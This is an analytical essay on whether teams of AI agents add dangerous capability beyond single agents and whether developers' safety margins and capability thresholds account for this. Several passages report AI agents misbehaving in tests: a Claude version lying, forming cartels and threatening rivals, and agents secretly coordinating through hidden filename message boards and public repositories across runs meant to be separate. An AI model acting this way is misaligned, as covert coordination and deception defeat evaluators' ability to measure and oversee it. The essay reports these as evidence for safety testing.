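Two groups of researchers who never spoke to each other would at best double the output of one. Doubling the workforce would produce 2.6 times the output only if it also made each researcher about 30% more productive, perhaps because one group's discoveries help the other. That may happen sometimes, but neither Ord's estimate nor the Opus 5.5 results suggest that it is normal for teams of agents.

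However, the comparison is inexact, because Ord's parameter describes how quickly a team finishes a given task, while Chan and colleagues describe the pace of a whole field. "Effective" labour may reflect researchers' quality as well as their number, in which case part of the 2.6 is unrelated to team size.

The exponent matters because it helps determine whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more research, say 40% more than the last. If twice as many researchers do twice the work, the next doubling takes 1.4/2, or 70%, as long as the last, and progress accelerates. Under Chan and colleagues' assumption, it takes only 54% as long. With λ = 0.5, the researchers do 1.41 times the work, so the next doubling takes almost exactly as long as the last. With logarithmic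 returns, each doubling of the workforce adds only a fixed amount of work, while the research required keeps growing by 40%, so progress eventually slows down.

The 40% is only an illustration, and with a lower figure even λ = 0.5 could produce acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used his own estimates to calculate that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

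Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI has a larger effect on research than Naam's argument might imply. In a report quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, guesses that perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress is due to AI. The guess relies on data that are not public and doesn't separate the effect of more agents from that of better ones. If most of the acceleration came from better models, Naam's doubts about teams would still stand.

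### Whether training will change the returns

All these estimates describe agents that are new to working together. Today's returns could therefore change if developers train models for teamwork, as Epoch AI expected. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, says he had expected that people would have to design organisations for their agents, much as they would build a company. He now thinks he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work.

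Neither writer measures the effect on λ, but even a modest rise would matter. At λ = 0.9, a team of 100 would work 63 times as fast as one agent and use only 1.6 times the agent-hours. Understanding AI says λ may well rise as companies improve their training. It adds that AI research may already suit teams better than Ord's range implies, because the Microsoft and Berkeley researchers found the greatest benefit on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

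Training can teach agents not to duplicate work or start too many helpers, but they must still wait for experiments to run. Naam suspects the limits may lie in the structure of machine-learning problems themselves. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's Noam Brown does not expect teams of agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he did not rule out a threefold gain. On Ord's figures, a hundredfold speedup would take about 720 agents at λ = 0.7 or 10,000 at λ = 0.5, and OpenAI has already run 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem. If Brown is right, something other than the supply of agents must be holding AI research back, and the obvious candidate is the wait for experiments.

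Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to use a lot of research effort at once as a technology that can improve. Forecasters then need to estimate how quickly that ability improves as well as how quickly the supply of researchers grows. If companies can double the number of agents every few months but take years to learn how to use twice as many well, most of the additional agents will contribute little in the meantime.

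Better training could also make the speed view more accurate. With a higher λ, the same speedup takes fewer resources. That may itself be dangerous, but it doesn't show whether teams can solve anything that one agent would never solve. To refute the view, training would have to raise the level at which a team with all the time it needs stops improving, and a single agent with as much time would have to remain unable to reach that level.

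## The case that model tests with a safety margin are enough

If teams mainly save time, or add ability only within limits a developer can estimate, the developer may not need to test them separately. It can test the model with the best tools and scaffolds it can build, leave a safety margin for whatever the tests missed, and test again as models and techniques improve. The largest developers broadly work this way.

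Teamwork is one of the many later improvements that the safety margin has to cover. Suppose *S* is the model's best test score, *m* is the margin and *D* is the level at which the model becomes dangerous. The developer needs extra safeguards unless *S* + *m* is below *D*. This approach works if *m* is at least as large as the gains that outsiders or the developer will add before the next test.

### Why developers rely on a margin

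A developer can't test every team that other people might build. With ten publicly available models, there are 715 possible combinations for a team of four agents if several agents may run the same model. There are at least 2,145 possible teams if the agents can work as peers, under a lead agent or in a hybrid of the two. If another company releases an eleventh model, the number of combinations rises to 1,001. Testers would also have to find good prompts and tools for each team, and a team may have a hundred agents.

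A developer that uses a safety margin needs only a reasonable upper estimate of what better scaffolds add. It can make this estimate by building several scaffolds, comparing their scores and allowing for more improvement than it has seen. This is the best argument for current practice, because no developer could test every possible team.

If a company retests its models, the safety margin only has to last until the next test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI can reopen a safety assessment when new data appear. If someone published a team scaffold that doubled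 a model's score on cyber tasks, either company could repeat its own tests with that scaffold and tighten its safeguards.

This works only while the developer controls access to the model. Once a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, are public or stolen, the developer can't add safeguards or withdraw the model. The margin for an open model therefore has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people use it.

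Frequent testing can also make the tests worse. Under its original policy, Anthropic had to test every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late while its staff improved their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The longer interval may improve the tests, but it also gives outsiders twice as long to improve their scaffolds between rounds, so the safety margin needs to be larger.

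Developers can partly make up for an uncertain margin by acting before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls the evidence preliminary but gives it as one reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

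A developer that acts this early is less likely to be surprised by the extra ability a team of agents adds. That ability would matter mainly for models that had looked clearly safe on their own. It also matters less where safeguards already exist. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. A high score from a team might show that these protections should be stronger, but the model would already have them.

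### What the thresholds apply to

A threshold can describe what a model can do, what a system built around it can do, or what people can do with its help. A threshold for what people can do covers teams of agents automatically, because it applies whether attackers use one agent or forty to make a weapon, but a threshold for what a model can do may not cover them. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explains that company's two levels of capability, mix these approaches.

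| Threshold | Operative words | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | What people can do with AI systems |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | What a well-resourced group of people could do using the model |
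| Anthropic: sabotage by misaligned AI | "highly relied on", with "extensive access to sensitive assets" | AI systems in the setting where people use them |
| Anthropic: automated research | "fully substitute" for research staff, or "double the rate of progress" | The company's models, or the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI: High | "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Systems, though OpenAI reports its findings by model |
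| OpenAI: Critical | "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" | Systems, though OpenAI reports its findings by model |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is worded broadly enough to cover teams of agents. It concerns a group with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. Without advanced AI, such a group would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and deploy a new weapon. A model crosses the threshold if the group could use it to do the work without that specialist. The definition doesn't limit the group to one running copy of the model, so the threshold would still be crossed if the group needed forty cooperating agents to replace the specialist.

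But a broadly worded threshold may still be tested narrowly. The main text of Anthropic's policy sets no rules for scaffolds, elicitation or teams of agents, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic could test one agent, find that it can't replace the specialist, and report that the model is below the threshold, even though the definition also covers the forty agents it didn't test.

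For its levels, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to The Decoder, systems at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level need them during development. OpenAI's framework is more explicit about elicitation than Anthropic's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, quotes it as treating "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. This fits the case for a margin, because it means the true capability may be higher than the test result. But a lower bound doesn't show how much higher, and the margin has to cover that difference.

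The Frontier Model Forum lists Google's Frontier Safety Framework with those of Anthropic and OpenAI and notes that capability tests play a similar role in all of them. OpenAI has not so far replaced this approach in response to the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

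One common way of assessing a new model, comparing it with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, is particularly sensitive to teamwork. The Forum says developers can usually rely on this comparison for models that are not among the most advanced. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, they infer that it poses no greater biological risk. This inference holds for teams only if the new model gains no more from teamwork than the old one. Suppose the old model scores 50 alone and 55 in a team, while the new one scores 45 alone but 60 in a team because its developer trained it to cooperate. Comparing the scores they got alone would wrongly rank the new model as safer.

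One way to avoid this mistake is to follow the Forum's own advice that a model may need a separate assessment when it gains a qualitatively new ability, such as using a computer or reasoning at length, even if it looks weaker on the usual benchmarks. Training for teamwork seems to be a change of this kind.

### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because a company can cross it without any single model doing anything remarkable in a test. One of the two ways to meet it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Replacing a whole staff would presumably take many agents working at once, so this part of the threshold already involves something like a team. A team that could do all the work, but at ten times the staff's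 cost, would not count.

The other way is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency from better algorithms, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years would bring an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled in speed if the company achieves an 81-fold improvement in one year.

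The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. If research as a whole had the returns that Ord estimated for teams of agents, doubling its speed would take 2.7 to 4 times as many agents.

Since this measure tracks the results of research, it includes whatever teams of agents contribute, and nobody has to guess which teams to test. But the results arrive late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's account through three versions of the prospectus for its planned share sale. In October 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

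The margin can also be very small. Anthropic's August risk report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, within 2% of the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's policy suggests that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which would give more warning.

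The policy partly addresses the delay by allowing Anthropic to act on expected as well as observed progress. On November 10, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the announcement concerns where the research is going. Neither statement shows that teams caused the acceleration. Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts, so outsiders can't fully check the reasons for its decision.

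A similar measure would be much less useful for weapons. A developer can watch its own research speed up and respond, but nobody wants to wait for successful attacks to increase before concluding that a model makes them easier. For weapons thresholds, developers have to test in advance and estimate what the tests missed.

### How large the margin should be

An early attempt to measure the right margin dates from March 2024. Researchers wanted to know how much modest further effort, by the developer or outsiders, could improve a model's abilities as an agent. They gave 195 moderately easy tasks to agents running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and limited each task to 500,000 tokens. The tasks included programming puzzles, server repairs and difficult science questions, but only two hacking exercises.

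The researchers first kept a simple scaffold and compared successive versions of GPT-4, from the raw model to one that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools. The success rate rose from 5% to 30%. They then kept the best version of the model and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight possible actions at each step, and a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%.

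These results are encouraging for anyone who relies on a margin, because they suggest that once a developer has trained a model well as an agent, outsiders can't easily improve it much with a better scaffold. The training itself had a far larger effect, about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with the best scaffold, so it would be a serious mistake to test a model before this training and leave only a small margin.

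But the gain of eight points was not statistically significant. Each success rate had a margin of error of about six points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been between zero and about 16 points. The researchers did not propose a specific safety margin, and they expected that substantial room for improvement remained. They also found that two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than their own simple one, so an outsider's scaffold can easily be worse than the developer's.

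The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are several generations old and every set-up it tested used a single agent. The success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, but that doesn't show that a team's would too. The agents in Anthropic's search for software flaws used about 600,000 tokens each and could build on one another's findings.

Developers have not replaced the study's estimate with a better one. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but in 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions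 later.

The same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N sampling. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these tests had seriously underestimated its models. But a test without best-of-N sampling misses some of what a single model can do through repeated attempts, so the safety margin has to cover that gap as well as whatever teamwork adds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has since moved from numerical margins to judgement. The May 2025 version allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The main text of the 2026 version gives no general figure for a margin and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. Developers can include evidence about teams in such an argument that a fixed margin would leave out. But outsiders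 will find it harder to tell when the argument has failed, because they have no figure to compare with the gains that people later achieve.

### Which team tests system cards report

In August 2026, Anderson found almost no team tests in system cards. The exceptions were what he called basic evaluations of multi-agent capability, in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. In that test, one version of Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. These results help judge how agents treat competitors, but they provide little evidence of what agents could achieve by working together.

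The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the following month, compares teams of different sizes. This weakens Anderson's claim, because Anthropic has now tested teams for two Opus models. However, these tests do not establish that team testing has become a normal part of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anderson does not connect the Opus 5 tests with any such decision. The Opus 5.5 comparison mainly shows how team size affects speed and leaves open whether a team can do something dangerous that one agent cannot.

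To inform a decision about a threshold, a team test would have to use tasks from the relevant area, such as breaking into a defended network, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. The developer would also have to decide in advance what happens if the team passes and the single agent fails. Otherwise, it could publish the team's result and still base its safeguards only on the single agent's lower score.

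Agents sometimes form teams during tests that are supposed to measure them separately. According to Anderson, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face set up a hidden message board using filenames in a compromised package manager, and used exploits that other agents shared there. The UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. If testers don't notice this, they may overestimate what one agent can do alone. That errs on the side of caution, but it also makes the gain from teamwork look smaller, because the agents counted as working alone already had help.

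### Whether a single-agent margin covers teams

A safety margin based on tests of single agents may be too small for a team. A developer might test a model with five scaffolds, find that the best scores eight points above the worst, and set a margin of 15 points. If each scaffold runs only one agent, that eight-point gap shows how much tools and prompts matter but doesn't measure the effect of agents exchanging findings. A margin nearly twice the gap therefore gives little assurance that a team's score would fall within it.

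The difference might not matter if teams added no more capability than a good set of tools does. Some experiments suggest they can add more, and Wang and colleagues found the largest gains on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded. A developer that measured its margin on moderately easy tasks, as the researchers did in 2024, could therefore underestimate the gain on the hard tasks that matter for a threshold. But teams in the coding study gained more on easy tasks, so the same margin could be too large if dangerous tasks resemble the ones in that study.

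Comparing scaffolds can also be misleading because a new scaffold may change the test. An experiment published in February 2026 measured the safety behaviour of six leading models under four set-ups, with 62,808 scored observations. The set-ups were the model by itself, one agent with tools, a team that included a critic, and a scaffold that split each question into parts for separate workers and combined their answers. The team's average safety score was 0.6 percentage points lower than that of the model by itself, a difference too small to matter by the experiment's standard. Splitting the questions lowered the score by 7.3 points.

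Much of this fall had little to do with how safely the models behaved. Many of the questions were multiple choice, but the scaffold almost never passed the answer options on to the workers, so they were answering a different kind of question. Passing the options on recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. The experiment measured behaviour such as bias and the tendency to flatter users, not dangerous capability, so we can't use it to decide how large a margin should be. But a test of dangerous capability could fail in the same way. If a lead agent doesn't tell its workers which network they may attack, the team's low score will reflect the missing instruction rather than the limits of teamwork.

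A developer could answer most of these objections without testing every possible team. It could run its most important tests with one or two well-designed teams, compare them with single agents on the same tasks, and include the difference in its margin. Other people might still build better teams, but the margin would then have to cover only the difference between a good team and a better one. The developer could save money by testing teams only when a single agent came close enough to a threshold that a team might cross it. It would need some evidence of how close that is.

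Teams that combine models from several companies would remain difficult to test. A developer can add publicly available models to its own team tests, but it can't include a competitor's model that doesn't exist yet. For those teams, it would still have to rely on a safety margin and retest when another company released a model that was strong where its own was weak.

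## Does a team beat the same budget spent on one agent?

A developer setting a margin that covers teamwork needs to know how much of a team's score comes from cooperation and how much from the extra computing that several agents use. Four recent studies tried to separate the two by holding some part of the budget equal. In two of them, teams mostly matched or did worse than single agents. In the other two, teams usually did better, sometimes by a lot.

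### When agents divide a fixed budget

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks in each of the five arrangements, with the same prompts and tools. One model missed two benchmarks because Anthropic retired it, which left 260 combinations. Single agents and teams had the same average budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so each team member had fewer tokens than an agent working alone.

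The table lists the benchmarks in order of the single agent's average success rate. The last two columns give the change relative to that rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
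| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The worst result, −70.0%, comes from independent agents that didn't communicate, so it is weak evidence about teamwork. Agents that communicated lost between 39% and 50% on the same benchmark. Across all six benchmarks, single agents solved 46.6% of tasks, teams with a lead agent 46.3% and teams of peers 47.7%. On average, dividing the budget among communicating agents made almost no difference, because a large gain on financial analysis offset a large loss on planning.

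Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to all 260 scores to predict when a team is worth using. In this equation, the effect of adding agents depends on how well a single agent already does. Ignoring smaller terms, the effect is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*p*, where *p* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. It reaches zero at *p* = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. More agents should help when the single agent's success rate is below 45%, but above that there is too little room for improvement to outweigh the coordination overhead.

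The 45% figure is much less certain than it looks. The 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the crossing point a long way in either direction. The 0.236 was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for results from the same benchmark being similar.

They also checked the rule on the software and command-line benchmarks, where it correctly predicted whether the best multi-agent arrangement would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 cases. But each case used only 20 tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, simulated a check of this size and found that the rule would be right about 74% of the time if a single agent's ability had a substantial effect, and 60% of the time if it had none. The rule would still beat a coin toss when ability had no effect, probably because a lucky run by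 the single agent both raises its score above 45% and makes the team look worse by comparison. Kim and colleagues' result of 15 out of 16 is higher than either figure, so it may also be partly due to luck.

The full equation accounted for only 37% of the variation in held-out scores (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler equation, using the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounted for 36%, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors added about one percentage point. The full equation was better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases. But it predicted scores poorly on a benchmark it had not been fitted to, which is what a developer facing a new kind of dangerous task would need it to do well.

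### How teams lose

Dividing a fixed budget among agents leaves fewer reasoning tokens for each turn. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 7.2 turns for a single agent, 27.7 for a lead with workers and 44.3 for a hybrid team. If each system used 4,800 reasoning tokens in total, the single agent would have about 670 per turn, the lead and its workers 170, and the hybrid team 110. Turns also increased faster than the number of agents. The fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave roughly 30 tokens per turn. This is an extrapolation, but it shows why the loss grows with team size when the total budget is fixed.

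The budgets may have been less equal than the average suggests. A single agent and a lead agent with workers solved almost the same share of tasks, yet Kim and colleagues report about three times as many successes per thousand tokens for the single agent. The two can't have used the same number of tokens, so the matching presumably left out some of what the agents wrote to one another. If so, the teams matched the single agent only by using more tokens.

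Information also gets lost between agents, though a lead agent that combines several reports can catch omissions. Kim and colleagues found that agents overlooked an established fact in 8.3% of cases under a lead, compared with 16% to 25% in single-agent runs. But teams make mistakes that a single agent can't, such as misreading a message or assigning the same job twice. These mistakes occurred at a rate of 1.8% under a lead agent and 12.4% in hybrid teams.

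Errors can also spread between agents. Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work mistakes caused as they passed through a system. With a single agent set at 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a lead with workers, because the lead checked the workers' results before combining them. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of less than 1.2, so the 17.2 does not mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. These estimates also added little to predictions of scores once the equation included the other measurements, so the divided budget is the better-supported explanation of the losses.

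Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. Their team had a lead agent that planned and spoke to the customer, one that had sole access to the database, and one that advised on policy. They compared this team with a single agent running the same model, across six models and three kinds of business. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed their basic technical checks, and tied in the other. On average, the team scored 28 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 12 to 44).

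The rule predicted that the team would help in two of these combinations, both in telephone support, but the success rate fell from 32.7% to 19.3% with one model and from 34.0% to 12.0% with the other. Each team's token limit was four times the amount that was enough for three quarters of the single agent's conversations, yet some teams still ran out. With Gemini 3 Flash, a single agent solved 91.3% of the telephone problems and the team solved 10.7%, and 68% of the team's conversations ended because it ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the weaker combinations, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

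Much of this failure came from the team's design. The lead agent never saw descriptions of the tools it was telling the database agent to use. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. About 13% of the orders named a tool that didn't exist. Yang and Shi had planned to fix a fault of this kind and rerun the experiment. Their fix raised the share of orders carried out as written to 72% in a small trial, but they did not rerun the main experiment. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general. The task, a conversation with one customer, also gives several agents little to explore in parallel.

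### When every agent gets the full time

Wang and colleagues asked how best to use 100 agents when each can work for 12 hours. Their 12 tasks came from nine fields, including formal mathematics, structural design and tuning kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). A program scored every solution, and on most tasks the agents could request a score as often as every few minutes. Each agent had the same working time whether it worked alone or in a team, so the only time team members lost was what they spent reading and writing messages.

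Ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 independent agents. More than half of that average gain comes from the mathematics task, where the teams nearly tripled the score. The median gain was 13%, and on three tasks the two methods scored within 2% of each other.

Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team that large, by 8% to 30%. On two of the four, the team of 100 also scored below the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Agents quickly copy a teammate's success, which helps at first but can leave everybody working on the same idea. In one team of nine, six members resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes, and eight finished with the same score.

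The evidence about very large teams is thin, because Wang and colleagues ran each task with 100 agents only once or twice, and the forum's index showed those agents only the newest posts and the ones they hadn't read. Teams larger than ten can do better than teams of ten. On a task of classifying the points of a network, two teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100, and none of the teams of ten did.

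### The expected best of N attempts

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a short piece of statistics. Suppose the score of one attempt follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score can then be written as μ + σ*Z*, where *Z* is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attempt with the highest *Z* also has the highest score, so the best of *N* attempts scores μ + σ × (the highest of *N* draws). On average, this gives:

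expected best of *N* = μ + σ·*a*_N

Here *a*_N is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. The chance that one draw falls below a value *z* is Φ(*z*), so the chance that all *N* do is Φ(*z*)^N. Numerical integration then gives *a*_N.

| Number of attempts, *N* | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, *a*_N | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

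The first ten attempts add 1.54 standard deviations to the expected best score, and the next 90 add only 0.97. This is why best-of-N sampling levels off, and why improving each attempt can be more useful than making more attempts.

An attempt can be one agent or one team. The network task, called Graph Node Classification, is the one on which a single agent averaged 52.1 and a team of ten 79.0, with standard deviations of 11.8 and 8.5. With 100 agents to spend, the formula gives:

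- 100 independent agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7
- Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1

The predicted gain from using teams is 12.7%, and the measured gain was about 17%, from 81.5 to 95.1. A single team of 100 agents would make only one attempt, for which *a*₁ = 0, so its expected score is its average, with no benefit from luck. Wang and colleagues found that the average score was lower with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks.

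By the same formula, if teams and agents vary equally, the best of ten teams of ten beats the best of 100 single agents when the team average is more than 2.51 − 1.54 = 0.97 standard deviations above the agent average. The required gap is 1.54 standard deviations with a budget of ten agents, which allows only one team, and 0.73 with 1,000 agents. A kind of team that loses to single agents at a small budget can therefore beat them at a larger one.

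On a task that involved locating the source of groundwater pollution, teams beat independent agents only at the larger of two budgets. A single agent averaged 49.1 and a team of ten averaged 76.5, and both varied by about 19 points. The best of ten independent agents scored 79.9, more than the average team. With ten times the budget, the best of ten teams scored 109.0 and the best of 100 independent agents scored 89.3, on a scale with no upper limit. An experimenter who compared only one team with ten independent agents would have concluded that teamwork did harm. Across 12 tasks, one team of ten beat the best of ten agents on eight, and the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 agents on ten.

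### Where the formula fails

On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams or independent agents would do better. It goes wrong when scores are far from a normal distribution, usually by overestimating how well independent agents will do.

On a task of placing advertisements on a grid, some agents failed badly and most of the others did about equally well. The failures raised the standard deviation to 17.9 around an average of 62.0. The formula assumes that scores spread equally far above and below the average, so it predicts that the best of 100 agents will score about 107, on a scale that stops at 100. The best actually scored 77.3. As a result, the formula predicted that teams would do 28% worse, when they did 0.7% better.

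A ceiling on scores causes a similar error. On one of the kernel tasks, the scores of independent agents bunched just below 12. The best of 100 scored 11.8, although the formula predicted 15.5. The average team scored 13.1, and eight of the ten teams beat every independent agent. The formula predicted a gain of 0.8% from teams, but the measured gain was 40%.

The best result from many attempts depends on the upper end of the score distribution, which an average and a standard deviation describe poorly. This limits the formula's use for assessing risk, where the concern is a rare success. If an agent fails 99 times in 100 and succeeds completely once, its average score is almost no guide to what repeated attempts will achieve.

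Depending on the task, team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents working the same number of hours. The extra tokens would hardly matter on Graph Node Classification, because doubling the number of independent agents to 200 raises their predicted best score only from 81.7 to 84.5. Where teams won by 1% or 2%, accounting for the extra tokens could reverse the result.

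The formula also helps explain how teams of the small model could match the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol on half the tasks at equal cost. GPT-5.6-sol had a high average but varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. On Graph Node Classification, one GPT-5.6-sol agent scored 83.0, more than the small model achieved for the same money. With a budget for five GPT-5.6-sol runs, the best of those runs scored 84.6, while the best of three small-model teams scored 86.9. The number of tasks on which the small model kept up depends on how it is priced. Wang and colleagues charged for time on their own graphics chips, but at the list price for tokens, the small model would have won on six of the eight tasks.

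### A game that only the team finished

Wang and colleagues found that extra time barely helped single agents on Graph Node Classification, where they averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. If teams mainly added speed, one agent given longer to work might do as well as a team, but the test shows little sign of this. It also gives little support to very small teams. Two agents sharing a forum for six hours averaged 57.4, while the better of two separate agents averaged 57.6, so the pair's entire gain came from having a second attempt.

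Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, the work by Microsoft and Berkeley researchers that Understanding AI reported. They used flat teams of three to five identical agents with a shared log. Each agent had to begin with a different approach and was to adopt a teammate's only after seeing a clearly better result.

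Park and colleagues' main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, goal and controls by trial and error. Each game has six to ten levels. On 25 games, teams of five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 8.0% of their attempts, while the best of five independent agents would have finished 2.2%. They calculated that matching a team of five would take 33 independent agents.

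Both methods failed to finish the same 21 of the 25 games, and two of the remaining four account for most of the difference. In one of these, a single agent succeeded in 9.4% of attempts and a team of three in 90%. In the other, LP85, a single agent failed all 64 times, while a team of five succeeded in 65% of its 20 attempts.

Single agents failed LP85 in all 64 attempts, but that doesn't quite prove Park and colleagues' claim that no single agent can solve it. An agent that succeeds 4.6% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of five independent agents would succeed is only about 21%, far below the team's 65%. So communication clearly helped, even if a single agent might have finished the game given many more attempts.

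Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves to test whether it could use the whole team's budget. On LP85, the single agent never succeeded in more than 10% of attempts at any level, while the team still succeeded in 90% of attempts at the fifth level. On a second game, the single agent never finished, while the team finished in 15% of attempts. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that a team only saves time, though it covers just two games and one model. More recent models such as GPT-6 Astra solve the benchmark easily, so LP85 was too hard for a single Sonnet 4.6 agent but not for single agents in general.

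Longer experiments gave similar results. In one, agents wrote a program to pack irregular shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 60 single agents working for three hours scored 0.883, and the best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945 with the same 180 agent-hours. Park and colleagues then allowed up to 72 hours. With Sonnet 4.6, the best of 12 single agents scored 0.891 and the better of two teams of four scored 0.910. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scores were 0.893 and 0.922. The teams used fewer agent-hours in total. But the best three-hour Sonnet 4.6 team scored higher than the best 72-hour one, probably because there were 20 three-hour teams and only two 72-hour teams, so luck has a large effect on these best scores.

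The logs of the best packing run show how agents built on each other's ideas. One agent noticed that its method left gaps and proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece, which took the score above 0.90. A third agent also counted contact with the walls of the box. The strongest single agent had tried placing pieces by contact too, but never made it work as well. A short message was enough to pass on the valuable part of the idea in this run, but the agents in Yang and Shi's team often left out what the next agent needed when they wrote short messages.

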